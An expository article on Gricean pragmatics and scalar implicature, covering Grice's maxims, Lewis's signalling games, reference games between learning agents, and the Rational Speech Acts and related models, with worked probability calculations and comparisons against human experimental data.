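# Gricean pragmatics and scalar implicature as a model for communication between learning agents

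## Scalar implicature, the cooperative principle and communication games

A scalar implicature is the inference from a weaker word that a stronger one on the same scale does not apply. A listener who hears "some of the students passed" usually concludes that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they had. The inference belongs to pragmatics, the part of linguistics that deals with what context and a speaker's purposes add to the meaning of words. Most later work builds on the account the philosopher Paul Grice gave in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He introduced the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without strictly saying it. *Convention* (1969), by the philosopher David Lewis, had already analysed how people come to share a language and modelled simple communication as a game that two players win or lose together. AI researchers now draw on both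 works, building artificial speakers and listeners that play such games and studying whether these agents can convey more than their messages literally mean.

In this field, the literal meaning of a message is the set of states in which it is true. In a class of three students, "Some of the students passed" is true if one, two or all three passed, because "some" means at least one. "All of the students passed" is true only in the last of these states. A listener who hears "some" and concludes "not all" rules out that state, although the literal meaning allows it.

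John Stuart Mill described this inference in 1865, before Grice developed his theory. In a passage cited in Bart Geurts's *Quantity Implicatures*, Mill considered a man who says he saw "some of your children to-day". Mill wrote that the hearer may infer that the man did not see them all, because otherwise "it is most likely that I should have said so". He added that this inference requires the man to have known whether the children he saw were all of them.

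### The cooperative principle and its maxims

Grice started from the observation that words such as "some", "or" and "and" seem to mean more in ordinary talk than the matching logical symbols do. He argued that the extra meaning comes from conditions that govern conversation whatever its subject. Some philosophers had treated it as a defect of natural language, and others as a sign that natural language has its own logic. Grice thought both sides were largely wrong to locate a difference in the words.

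Grice illustrated the difference between saying and implicating with a conversation about a friend who has taken a job in a bank. Asked how the friend is getting on, B answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B has implicated something he did not say, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might give in to the temptations of the job.

What lets the listener get from one to the other is an assumption that Grice called the cooperative principle. Talk usually has a purpose or direction that the participants accept, and each of them should contribute what that purpose requires at that point. He sorted the more specific rules, or maxims, into four categories:

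- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more than it requires.
- Quality: try to make your contribution true. Do not say what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

Grice suspected that the maxim "be relevant" makes the second maxim of quantity, which is not to say more than is needed, unnecessary. He also conceded that "be relevant" leaves open questions he found very hard. He thought the maxims also apply outside language. For example, someone helping to mend a car should hand over four screws when four are needed, not two or six. Grice hoped to show that anyone who cares about exchanging information has reason to follow the maxims, but he doubted that he could do so yet.

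The first half of the maxim of quantity explains why "some of the students passed" implicates "not all". "All of the students passed" would have been more informative, because it is true in fewer states, and it takes no more effort to say. A cooperative speaker who believed it would have said it, provided the listener wanted to know. From the maxim alone, the listener can infer only that the speaker does not believe that all of them passed. If the listener can also assume that the speaker knows the results, which is Mill's condition, the listener can conclude that the speaker believes that not all of them passed.

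According to the overview *Approaches to scalar inferences* (2025), the linguist Laurence Horn was the first to explain pairs like "some" and "all" in this way, in 1972. Grice's paper does not work through that pair, but one of his examples of quantity shows what happens when the speaker lacks the assumed knowledge. A is planning a holiday in France, would like to visit a friend on the way, and asks where the friend lives. B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less informative than A needs, but A can still see B as cooperative by supposing that B lacked the evidence for a more exact answer, which would therefore have broken the maxim of quality. B thus implicates that he does not know the town. When a speaker says less than the listener needs, the listener can conclude "not all" if the speaker is knowledgeable, but "he doesn't know" if the speaker is not. A listener who cannot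 tell whether the speaker is knowledgeable therefore cannot tell which conclusion to draw.

### Scales

The derivation depends on comparing what the speaker said with something the speaker could have said. The other messages that the listener supposes were open to the speaker are the alternatives. For scalar implicature a scale supplies them. A scale is a set of expressions ordered by logical strength, so that a sentence with the stronger word entails the same sentence with the weaker one. Horn (2021), in *Some reflections on scalar strength*, lists among others:

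- some, many, most, all
- or, and
- satisfactory, good, excellent
- warm, hot, boiling
- might, should, must

A guest who calls the dinner "good" suggests that it was not excellent, and a host who offers "coffee or cake" suggests that the guest should not have both.

To form a scale, expressions must differ in logical strength, and linguists commonly also require that they belong to the same domain of meaning, be the same part of speech, and be equally complex. The complexity requirement excludes "some but not all", which is longer than "some" as well as more informative. If listeners treated "some but not all of the students passed" as an alternative to "some of the students passed", they would infer that it is false, and hence that everyone passed. This would contradict the inference from "all" that not everyone passed. Some pairs differ in strength but give no inference. "Ferrari" is more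 specific than "car", but a person who mentions his car does not normally suggest that it is something other than a Ferrari.

Negation reverses a scale. "Not all of the students passed" is weaker than "none of the students passed", so a listener who hears the first concludes that some did pass. The maxim of Quantity predicts this reversal without an extra rule, because the listener always asks why the speaker didn't use the more informative sentence, whichever word it contains.

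When asked, people readily infer "not all" from "some" in simple sentences, but they do so much less often when "some" is inside the scope of another quantifier. *Approaches to scalar inferences* describes an experiment by Geurts and Pouscoulous (2009) in which over 90% of participants agreed that "Fred heard some of the Verdi operas" implies that he did not hear all of them. Only 27% agreed that "All students heard some of the Verdi operas" implies that none of the students heard them all.

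Scales are not the only source of alternatives, however. Geurts gives the example of someone who asks who is coming to a meeting and is told "Albinoni, Boccherini, and Corelli". The listener may infer that nobody else is coming, although no word in the answer has a stronger alternative on a scale that would supply the missing names. The listener only has to reason that the speaker would have mentioned a fourth person if he believed one was coming. Artificial agents usually face alternatives of this looser kind, since their designers give them a set of messages without ready-made scales.

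### Working out an implicature and taking it back

Grice named several marks of a conversational implicature, the kind that arises from the maxims, and two of them have become standard tests.

The first is calculability. A listener must be able to work out the implicature from the meaning of the words, the cooperative principle and the context, even if in practice he grasps it at once. Extra content that can't be worked out this way comes from the words themselves, and Grice called it a conventional implicature. For example, "Harry is rich but dull" conveys a contrast that "Harry is rich and dull" does not. A listener can't infer that contrast by reasoning about the speaker's helpfulness and has to know how English speakers use "but".

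The second test is cancellability, which means that the speaker can withdraw the implicature without contradicting himself. "Some of the students passed; in fact, all of them did" is consistent, but "Some of the students passed; in fact, none of them did" is a contradiction because it denies the literal meaning of the first clause. Grice explained the difference by noting that speakers may opt out of the cooperative principle, which removes any implicature that depends on it. An implicature can also fail to arise because the context makes clear that the speaker is opting out.

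Cancellability is useful evidence of an implicature but a poor definition of one, because some implicatures are hard to cancel. A parent who answers "How many children do you have?" with "Two. In fact, four" sounds odd, because the parent had no good reason to say "two" in reply to that question. Speakers can also withdraw things that are not implicatures. "Every student speaks two languages" can mean that they all speak the same two, and a speaker can rule out that meaning in the next sentence, even though it comes from a grammatical ambiguity and not an implicature.

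Some linguists have used this second point to defend a rival theory, in which the grammar of a sentence can contain a silent operator that works roughly like "only". "Some of the students passed" would then have one reading equivalent to "only some of the students passed", and a listener could arrive at "not all" by choosing that reading, without reasoning about why the speaker chose those words. The best evidence for this theory is that people conclude from sentences such as "Everyone is allowed to eat pizza or pasta" that each person may choose. Gricean reasoning reaches this conclusion only with the further assumption that everyone has the same options. The low figure for the embedded Verdi sentence counts against the grammatical theory, as does the case of the ignorant speaker, which the theory can explain only by using Grice's reasoning. For plain sentences like the one about the students,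 Grice's account explains more with fewer special assumptions. Unlike the grammatical theory, it also specifies what an artificial listener should compute, which is what a speaker in each possible state would have said.

### Signalling games and reference games

Grice took two things for granted: that the speaker wants to help, and that the words already mean something. Lewis's work bears on both.

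W. V. Quine had objected that the conventions of language cannot have begun as agreements, because people would have needed a language to make the first one. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement, only a recurring coordination problem, a situation in which people want their actions to fit together and more than one combination would work. For example, in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Both parties wanted to be reconnected, which required one to call back while the other waited. Residents came to expect the original caller to call back. The opposite rule would have worked almost as well if enough people had started to follow it.

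A convention in this sense is a regularity that everyone follows, that everyone expects the others to follow, and that each person prefers to follow as long as the others do. Lewis's fuller definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that some other regularity would have worked too and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A language is a large-scale convention, since a Welsh speaker mainly cares that the neighbours speak Welsh too.

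Lewis's signalling game applies the idea to single messages. The speaker observes the state of the world but can only send a signal. The listener sees the signal but not the state, and has to act. The payoff depends on whether the act suits the state, and in the basic version both players want the same acts in the same states. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, retell Lewis's example from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British are coming and hangs one lantern if by land, two if by sea. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and prepares the matching defence. Their rules form a Nash equilibrium, because neither man can do better by changing his own rule while the other keeps his. The opposite code, two for land and one for sea, would also be an equilibrium.

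The sexton and Revere can also settle into a worse equilibrium, in which the sexton hangs one lantern whatever he sees. Revere's best response is then to ignore the lantern and prepare some all-purpose defence, and once he ignores it, the sexton gains nothing by varying the signal. A common interest therefore makes communication possible but does not guarantee it.

Lewis assumed rational players with elaborate beliefs about one another. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that signalling can arise without such rationality or beliefs, either through natural selection or through trial and error, if individuals repeat what has worked. The second result made the game interesting for machine learning, where trial and error is a standard way to train a program.

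The communication game that AI researchers use most is the reference game. A speaker and a listener see the same set of objects, but only the speaker knows which one is the target, and the listener must identify it from the speaker's message. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such tasks, describes one in which the players see three colour swatches and the speaker describes one of them. A phrase like "plain blue" can refer to different swatches depending on the other two. Both players earn the same payoff when the listener picks correctly, so their interests coincide. This shared reward plays the role that the cooperative principle plays in Grice's theory.

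Scalar implicature fits easily into a reference game. Suppose one picture shows five apples, three of them red, and another shows five red apples. The target is the first picture, and the speaker says "some of the apples are red", which is true of both. A listener who uses only the literal meaning has to guess and will be right half the time. A listener who reasons that the speaker could have said "all", and that "all" would have been a better choice for the second picture, picks the first every time. The speaker could have removed the risk by saying "some but not all of the apples are red", which is three words longer.

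Brevity is the practical reason to care about implicature in machines. Unger and Buschmeier (2025) explain in *Conversational Implicatures* that, on Grice's account, shared maxims let speakers convey what they intend with more economical utterances than fully literal ones. An agent that reports to a person or another agent can be brief in the same way. But if the listener does not draw the inference the speaker counts on, the short message fails half the time in the apple game, and a longer, explicit message would have been better.

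### Agents that learn to communicate

In this setting, a learning agent is a program with a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A speaker's policy maps a target and its surroundings to a message, and a listener's policy maps a message and the same surroundings to a choice. Training adjusts the policy in one of two main ways. The designer can train the policy to reproduce supplied data, such as descriptions that people have written, or use reinforcement learning, which lets the agent act and makes actions that earn reward more likely.

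In self-play, an agent learns from reward by playing with current or earlier copies of itself. The method is best known from competitive games, where the opponent automatically gets harder as the agent improves (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). In a reference game, the two sides instead cooperate to develop a code. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026), a speaker first plays the game with itself until it has developed a protocol, then plays with a separate listener and refines the protocol. Designs also differ in how much feedback the agents get. In an earlier design, the listener learned the correct answer after every round, whereas *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) trains both agents only on the outcome of the game.

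High scores in such games don't show what the symbols mean to the agents. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) reports that most studies do not examine whether agents that coordinate also interpret their symbols alike. Implicature adds a further difficulty because, as Grice pointed out, a listener must know the conventional force of the words to work out what they implicate. "Some" implicates "not all" only because its literal meaning leaves "all" open.

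Agents that invent their signals from nothing start with random policies, so at first no symbol is true of some pictures and false of others. No symbol is therefore stronger than another, and the listener cannot ask why the speaker passed over the stronger one. Suppose two such agents learn the apple game, and the speaker uses one symbol for the picture with three red apples and another for the picture with five. Because the speaker never uses the first symbol for five red apples, "not all" is part of that symbol's meaning for these agents, though an observer might translate it as "some" and credit the listener with inferring "not all". The pair has a convention in Lewis's sense, since swapping the two symbols would have worked equally well. The agents score perfectly whether the listener infers "not all" or has learned it as part of the symbol's meaning, so it takes separate tests to distinguish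 the two.

This can change once a pair of agents has settled on one symbol that covers both pictures and another that covers only the second. The listener then has a weaker and a stronger message to compare, so an implicature becomes possible. Agents that learn from human language have such pairs of messages from the start. Grice allowed that a conversational implicature may in turn become part of a word's conventional meaning, though he thought that anyone who claims this of a particular word must give a special justification.

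## How recursive reasoning turns "some" into "not all"

In Grice's derivation, the listener compares what the speaker said with what the speaker would have said in other states, so the listener needs a model of the speaker. A speaker who chooses words to suit the listener also needs a model of the listener, and the two models could refer to each other endlessly. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, stopped this regress by starting from a listener who interprets words only by their literal meaning. Their model became the core of the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) framework, in which each new speaker or listener reasons about the previous one.

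### The three agents

An RSA model begins with a list of possible states and a list of messages. A lexicon records which messages are true in which states. The prior, P(state), is the probability the listener gives each state before hearing anything. Each message can also have a cost, for instance because it is long. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, define the agents as follows, where ∝ means "in proportion to":

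- Literal listener: L0(state | message) ∝ P(state) if the message is true in that state, and 0 if it is false
- Pragmatic speaker: S1(message | state) ∝ exp(alpha × [log L0(state | message) − cost(message)])
- Pragmatic listener: L1(state | message) ∝ S1(message | state) × P(state)

L0(state | message) is the probability L0 assigns to a state after hearing a message. Dividing each value by the total over all states (for a listener) or all messages (for a speaker) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

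L0 rules out every state in which the message is false and keeps the relative odds of the others. S1 knows the state and scores each message by the logarithm of the probability L0 would give that state after hearing it. A false message would make that probability zero and its logarithm minus infinity, so S1 never sends one. If messages cost nothing, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and S1 picks each message with probability proportional to L0(state | message) raised to the power alpha. L1 then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each state by the probability that S1 would send the message in that state.

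The construction can continue. S2 chooses messages by how L1 would interpret them, L2 reasons about S2, and so on. The number here goes up with each new speaker, as it does in Zaslavsky and colleagues' work, but other papers count differently. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) raise the number at every step and write L0, S1, L2, S3, so their L2 is L1 here and their S3 is S2. Monroe and Potts (2015), in *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model*, start from a literal speaker, s0, who picks at random among the true messages when message costs are equal. Their listener l1 reasons about s0, and their speaker s1 reasons about l1. Their l1 is therefore a different agent from L1, which reasons about a speaker who tries to be informative.

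### The implicature in numbers

*Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) uses a small game that the linguist Gerhard Jäger devised for studying scalar implicature. For the class of students, the three states are that none passed, that some but not all passed, and that all passed. The messages are "none", "some" and "all". "Some" is true in the last two states, and each of the other messages is true in only one. Suppose that the three states are equally likely, that messages cost nothing, and that alpha is 1.

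After "some", L0 rules out the first state and divides its belief equally between the other two, giving each 1/2.

If some but not all passed, S1 always says "some", because it is the only true message. If all passed, both messages are true. L0 infers the right state with probability 1 from "all" and 1/2 from "some". S1 chooses each message in proportion to these probabilities, so it says "all" 2/3 of the time and "some" 1/3 of the time.

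L1 now hears "some". A speaker in the middle state would always have said it, and a speaker in the last state would have said it a third of the time. The odds are therefore 1 to 1/3, or 3 to 1, and L1 gives "some but not all" a probability of 3/4. One more round of the same reasoning raises this to 5/6:

| State | L0 after "some" | S1 says "some" | L1 after "some" | S2 says "some" | L2 after "some" |
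|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None passed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some but not all | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/6 |
| All passed | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |

Further rounds raise the listener's probability of "not all" to 7/8, then 9/10, approaching 1 without reaching it. The literal meanings of the words stay the same throughout, and L1 still assigns "all passed" a probability of 1/4, so a speaker can cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, all of them did".

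### What alpha, the prior and the cost do

Alpha, the rationality parameter, controls how strongly the speaker favours the more useful message. In this game, L1's probability for "some but not all" is (1 + 2^alpha) / (2 + 2^alpha). With alpha at 4, S1 says "all" 16 times out of 17 when all passed, and L1's probability is 17/18.

With alpha at 0, the speaker picks at random among the true messages, and L1 still gives "some but not all" a probability of 2/3. A speaker who knows that some but not all passed has only one true message, whereas a speaker who knows that all passed has two, so "some" is better evidence for the first state. Part of the inference therefore does not depend on the speaker trying to be informative. In *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation*, Franke (2011) similarly argues that simple quantity implicatures follow from rational interpretation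 of the literal meanings, without a maxim requiring speakers to give all the relevant information they have.

The prior can outweigh the implicature. If "all passed" were three times as likely beforehand as "some but not all", L0 would give "some but not all" a probability of 1/4 after hearing "some". L1 would raise this to 7/16, so "all passed" would still be more likely. A cost on the stronger message also weakens the inference, because it gives the speaker another reason to avoid that message. With equal priors, if "all" cost log 2 (about 0.7) more than "some", S1 would use the two messages equally often when all passed, and L1's probability for "some but not all" would fall from 3/4 to 2/3.

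Raising alpha and adding rounds both strengthen the inference in the examples so far, so it is tempting to treat them as interchangeable. Zaslavsky and colleagues showed that they differ by working out what the recursion maximises. It is the sum of two terms:

- the randomness of the speaker's choices, which they measure as entropy
- alpha times the expected utility, which is the average of log L(state | message) minus cost

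Randomness in the speaker's choices can be interpreted as low effort, because a speaker who always finds the exact word has to choose more carefully than one who says anything that fits. Each update of the speaker or the listener increases the weighted sum of this randomness and communicative success, or leaves it unchanged. Alpha sets the weight of success relative to effort, and extra rounds move the pair closer to the best compromise for that alpha.

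Zaslavsky and colleagues showed that another round of recursion does not always improve communication, disproving a conjecture that earlier researchers had based on simulations. The listener's updates never lower expected utility, but the speaker's can, because the speaker trades utility against effort. In one of Zaslavsky and colleagues' simulations, with three states and three messages, expected utility rose over the rounds when alpha was 1.2 and fell when it was 0.9.

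They also proved that alpha = 1 is a threshold when the states are equally likely, messages cost nothing, and there are as many messages as states. If every message fits every state at least slightly, the best solution below the threshold is a speaker who chooses at random and a listener who learns nothing. Above it, the best solution is a perfect code. A lexicon with strictly false messages, like the one for "some" and "all", keeps communication from collapsing completely, but the threshold still matters. With alpha at 1/2, L1 assigns "some but not all" a probability of about 0.71, and further rounds never raise it above 3/4. With alpha at 4, the second-round listener assigns a probability of only about 1 in 100,000 to all having passed.

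Zaslavsky and colleagues regard RSA's preference for random choice as a flaw, and they proposed a variant, RD-RSA, based on rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with compression under limited resources. In this variant, effort is the amount of information that messages carry about states, and the speaker favours messages that are already common. The difference appears when the speaker has an extra word that fits everyone, such as "friend". With alpha at 0.5, both speakers convey little, but the RSA speaker uses all the available words almost equally often, while the RD-RSA speaker says "friend" every time.

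### Always choosing the best option

Iterated best response (IBR) uses the same back-and-forth reasoning, but each agent picks its single best option, breaking ties at random. In the game with the students, a best-responding speaker who knows that all passed always says "all", because L0 would then be right every time, compared with half the time for "some". Only speakers who know that some but not all passed now say "some", so the best-responding listener who hears it concludes "not all" with certainty after one round, and further rounds change nothing. RSA approaches the same result as alpha grows, and at alpha = 10 its L1 already assigns "not all" a probability of 1025/1026.

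Franke's version also specifies how to build the game from a sentence and its alternatives. Two situations count as the same state if the same alternatives are true in both. The speaker knows the state, and both players want the listener to identify it as precisely as possible. The reasoning starts from the assumption that messages are true.

Certainty matters most when an inference takes more than one round of reasoning. Franke applies his model to "You may take an apple or a pear", a simpler version of the pizza-or-pasta sentence that linguists have used against Gricean accounts. People who hear it conclude that they may take whichever they like. The alternatives are "You may take an apple" and "You may take a pear", and there are three possible states: only apples are allowed, only pears are allowed, or the listener may choose.

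1. After "an apple or a pear", the literal listener gives each state 1/3. After "an apple", it gives 1/2 to "only apples" and 1/2 to "either".
2. The best-responding speaker therefore uses one of the short sentences in every state. If only apples are allowed, it always says "an apple". If either is allowed, it says "an apple" half the time and "a pear" the other half.
3. The listener who reasons about this speaker takes "an apple" to mean that only apples are allowed, and "a pear" to mean that only pears are. It does not expect to hear "an apple or a pear" at all, so it falls back on the literal meaning and gives each state 1/3.
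4. A speaker who wants to convey a free choice can now see that the short sentences would mislead. "An apple or a pear" gives a one-in-three chance of being understood, which is the best available.
5. The next listener concludes from "an apple or a pear" that either is allowed.

RSA does not reach this result by the same steps. With alpha at 1 and equal priors, the listener L1 assigns the "either" state a probability of only 5/21 after "an apple or a pear", down from 1/3, and a second round leaves it at about 0.24. The RSA speaker uses every true message some of the time, so "an apple or a pear" never becomes a reliable sign of the "either" state.

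IBR needs an extra assumption to do this. In step 3 the listener needs a rule for interpreting messages that no speaker should have sent, and a different rule could give a different answer. RSA needs no such rule, because every true message has some probability of being sent. RSA also gives degrees of belief, which a researcher can compare with how confident people are, whereas IBR gives only the winning interpretation.

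### Why the natural code wins

The shared reward alone does not explain why "some" should convey "not all". If speakers could send any message in any state, there would be six ways to pair the three states one-to-one with the three messages, and each would let the listener identify the state every time. In two of these codes, "all" conveys that nobody passed. All six are Nash equilibria, like the two lantern codes in Lewis's example, and players who know only the payoffs have no reason to expect one over another.

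RSA and IBR choose between possible codes by starting from literal meaning. Jäger and Ebert's *Pragmatic Rationalizability* treats the literal meaning of a signal as its default interpretation, and speakers and listeners calculate best responses from there. If the lexicon swapped "some" and "all", the same calculation would lead to the reversed code, with the same payoff. If every message fitted every state, RSA could not select a code, because L0 would learn nothing from any message, S1 would have no reason to prefer one, and L1 would learn nothing either. According to Franke, starting from true messages lets IBR single out the one equilibrium that matches what people do, which he counts as its advantage over earlier accounts that used standard equilibrium concepts.

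Both models also build in Grice's maxim of quality by assuming that speakers never say anything false. In *Gricean equilibria in a general signaling game*, Chatain drops this restriction and asks whether the maxims could follow from cooperation alone. His speaker may send any signal, and both players get the same payoff, which is highest when the listener guesses exactly what the speaker believes. A speaker counts as Gricean if he sends only messages he is certain are true, and never a weaker message when a stronger one would also be true.

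When the speaker always knows whether all or only some of the cookies are gone, the Gricean way of using "some" and "all" is an equilibrium. The same behaviour is also Gricean in a language where "some" literally means "only some", so an observer cannot tell from the behaviour which literal meaning "some" has. The same problem arises with agents that invent their own symbols for the apple game. Once speakers can be nearly certain without being certain, the Gricean equilibrium often disappears, because under many natural payoffs a speaker who is 99% sure that all the cookies are gone does better to say "all". Chatain concludes that the maxims are substantial assumptions about what the players expect and want, and do not follow from cooperation and rationality alone. He leaves open whether a weaker maxim that requires only high confidence would survive.

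Jacob and colleagues let literal meaning influence the outcome in another way. Their model, RECo (short for Regularized Conventions), puts the ordinary meaning of words into the players' goals. Each player tries to maximise

success rate − message costs − lambda × distance from default use

Message costs apply only to the speaker. Default use is how people would normally produce or interpret each message, which may differ from its strict literal meaning. The distance from default use is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and lambda sets the penalty for that distance. When lambda is very large, the listener in the student game stays near fifty-fifty after "some". When it is small, the players can use "some" almost only for "some but not all".

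Jacob and colleagues illustrate the idea with similar colours. In one code the target swatch is "blue" and its neighbour "purple". In another the target is "purple" and its neighbour "green", which no English speaker would expect. Both codes succeed every time, but the penalty favours the first because it is much closer to default use.

To find such a code, the players update their policies in rounds, each time shifting towards whatever does well against their partner's average behaviour so far and giving less weight to options that are unusual by default. Jacob and colleagues prove that the players' average behaviour converges on equilibria of the penalised game, in a somewhat weaker sense than Nash's, and that each player's average policy stays within about 1/lambda of default use. The procedure closely resembles RSA, and they describe it as a variant that averages over all levels of reasoning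 and returns to the default at each one. This has the advantage that the result no longer depends on how many rounds a modeller chooses to run.

RECo reproduces the inference from "some" to "not all". It also handles messages that the lexicon does not distinguish. "I started the car" suggests that the car started normally, and "I got the car to start" suggests that something was wrong, although both sentences fit either situation. RSA's literal listener interprets two such messages identically, so the basic model cannot assign the longer one to the rarer situation without substantial changes. RECo can, using the differences in message cost and in how common the situations are.

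### Tests against human choices

Frank and Goodman tested their model in a reference game. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, report 745 online participants in the United States, each of whom contributed one trial. Everyone saw three objects that differed in two of three features: colour, shape and texture. There were seven types of display, depending on how many objects shared the target's features. Participants then placed bets adding up to 100, in one of three conditions:

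- In the speaker condition, 206 people bet on which of two words a speaker would use for a given object.
- In the salience condition, 276 people learned that a speaker had referred to one of the objects with a word they did not know, and bet on which object it was.
- In the listener condition, 263 people got a known word, such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant.

Frank and Goodman used the salience bets as the prior, since some objects attract attention whatever the speaker says. They set alpha to 1 and gave all words the same cost. Under these settings, the speaker chooses each word that fits the target with probability inversely proportional to the number of objects the word fits.

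The critical display contained, for example, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. "Blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so a speaker who means the blue square uses them equally often. A speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time, because it fits only that object, and "blue" the other third. If all the objects are equally salient, a listener who hears "blue" should therefore assign a probability of 3/5 to the blue square and 2/5 to the blue circle.

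The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at r = 0.98 for speakers and r = 0.99 for listeners. Salience alone did not predict the listeners' bets (r = 0.19). Excluding the easy cases, in which the word fitted only one object or ruled an object out, lowered the listener correlation to 0.87. This was still impressive for a model with no parameters adjusted to the data, and the experiment became the standard reference for later work.

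However, Frank and Goodman did not compare their listener with one who combines literal meaning with salience but doesn't reason about the speaker. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*. They pointed out that only about 17% of the original trials used displays like the one with the blue square, where reasoning about the speaker can single out the target. In about a third, the literal meaning was enough to identify it, and in about 40%, reasoning about the speaker would not have helped.

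A repeat of the experiment had 3,374 participants and more of the critical displays. The literal listener fitted the listeners' choices slightly but significantly better than RSA did, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87. On the critical displays, listeners chose the object that RSA favours 49% of the time after a colour word and 46% after a shape word, which is no better than guessing. In a second experiment, with only critical displays, they chose it 64% of the time after a colour word but still only 45% after a shape word.

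The speakers in the same study behaved much as RSA predicts, and their choices correlated with the model at 0.93. When only one word identified the target, 90% or more chose it. In these brief online games, then, people choose informative words when speaking but seldom reason about what an informative speaker would have said when listening. Frank and Goodman's correlation of 0.98 for speakers is good evidence for S1, but their 0.99 for listeners is only weak evidence for L1, because a model of a listener who doesn't reason about the speaker fits such choices just as well.

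Other data give more support to pragmatic listeners but hardly distinguish between the rival versions. Jacob and colleagues compared several models with human judgements from four reference tasks. Across all four, the literal listener's predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.74, compared with 0.90 for a listener who gives the best response to a literal speaker and 0.95 or 0.96 for RSA, RD-RSA and RECo. These are each model's best results after adjusting its parameters, so a difference of 0.01 means little. In one task, the literal listener did as well as the others.

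The number of rounds matters more than the choice among these versions. Zaslavsky and colleagues used data from a game with three faces, one with glasses and a moustache, one with only a moustache, and one with glasses and a hat. With suitable settings, RSA matched listeners at 0.98 after one round and RD-RSA at 0.97 after five. For almost every setting they tried, the fit improved over the first few rounds and then got worse, so people seem to stop after a few rounds of reasoning.

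Jacob and colleagues also used 46,994 descriptions that people had written in colour games, where the listener must pick one of three swatches. They first trained a literal listener on part of the data and then added the reasoning. The literal listener picked the right colour 83.3% of the time, RSA 83.4% and RECo 83.6%, but the best-responding listener was right only 74.3% of the time. The trained literal listener took all three swatches as input along with the description, so it could learn from the examples much of what the reasoning would otherwise have added.

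## What the listener must infer about the speaker's knowledge, goal and alternatives

In the calculations for the students' exam, the speaker knew the results and wanted to convey them exactly, and both players had the same short list of messages and the same lexicon. A listener who meets an unfamiliar speaker has to infer or guess these things, and a mistake about any of them can lead the listener to infer "not all" when it is false or miss it when it is true.

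### What the speaker knows

In Grice's account, a listener who hears "some of the students passed" infers "not all of them passed" in two steps, which the linguist Uli Sauerland separated. The first conclusion, called the primary implicature, is that the speaker does not believe that all the students passed. The second, called the secondary implicature, is that the speaker believes that not all of them did. The second follows from the first only if the speaker has an opinion, meaning that they believe either that all passed or that not all did. The primary implicature rules out the first of these beliefs, so the other remains. If the speaker has seen only half the results, they have no opinion in this sense, and the listener should stop at the primary implicature.

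Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, built the speaker's knowledge into the RSA model. Their speaker makes an observation, which may leave several states open, and scores each message by its average success over those states:

- S1(message | observation) ∝ exp(alpha × average of log L0(state | message)), where the average weights each state by how likely the speaker thinks it is
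- L1(state | message) ∝ P(state) × the sum, over possible observations, of P(observation | state) × S1(message | observation)

The listener knows how much the speaker has looked at but not what the speaker saw, so the second formula sums over the possible observations. If a message is false in any state the speaker still considers possible, its average score is minus infinity, so the speaker sends only messages it is certain are true.

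For example, suppose Laura has received three letters and says that some of them contain checks. The four states, from no checks to three, are equally likely, the messages are "none", "some" and "all", and alpha is 1. After "some", L0 assigns probability 1/3 to each of the states with one, two and three checks.

If Laura has opened all three letters and found three checks, L0 would infer the right state with probability 1 from "all" and 1/3 from "some", so she says "some" a quarter of the time. If she has found one or two checks, she always says "some". A listener who hears "some" therefore weighs one, two and three checks in the ratio 1 to 1 to 1/4.

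Now suppose Laura has opened only two of the three letters and both had checks. She can't say "all", because the third letter may be empty, so "some" is the only message she knows to be true. The same holds if only one of the two had a check. If neither did, she can't be sure that any of the three messages is true. A listener who hears "some" therefore learns only that Laura found at least one check. The chance of that is 2/3 if one of the three letters has a check, and 1 if two or three do. So two checks and three checks stay equally likely, whatever the value of alpha.

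| Letters Laura has opened | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Two | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| One | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

When she has opened only one letter, three checks becomes the most likely state, because the more checks there are, the more likely she was to find one. A listener who wrongly assumed that she had opened all three letters would give this state a probability of 1/9 instead of 1/2.

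Goodman and Stuhlmüller gave stories like this one to 50 people recruited online. Each story said that the letters "almost always" had checks inside, so that a low estimate could not just reflect the participant's prior expectations. Laura then said how many letters she had looked at and that some of them had checks. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of checks, and also bet on whether Laura knew the exact number.

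When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet much less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, they did not bet more on two checks than on three, and they bet significantly more on three than when she had seen all the letters. These comparisons exclude participants who disagreed with the story about what Laura knew, which left 32, 29 and 44 of the 50 in the one-, two- and three-letter conditions. With so few people, the lack of a difference between bets on two and three checks is weak evidence by itself. The increase in bets on three checks is better evidence that listeners take the speaker's knowledge into account.

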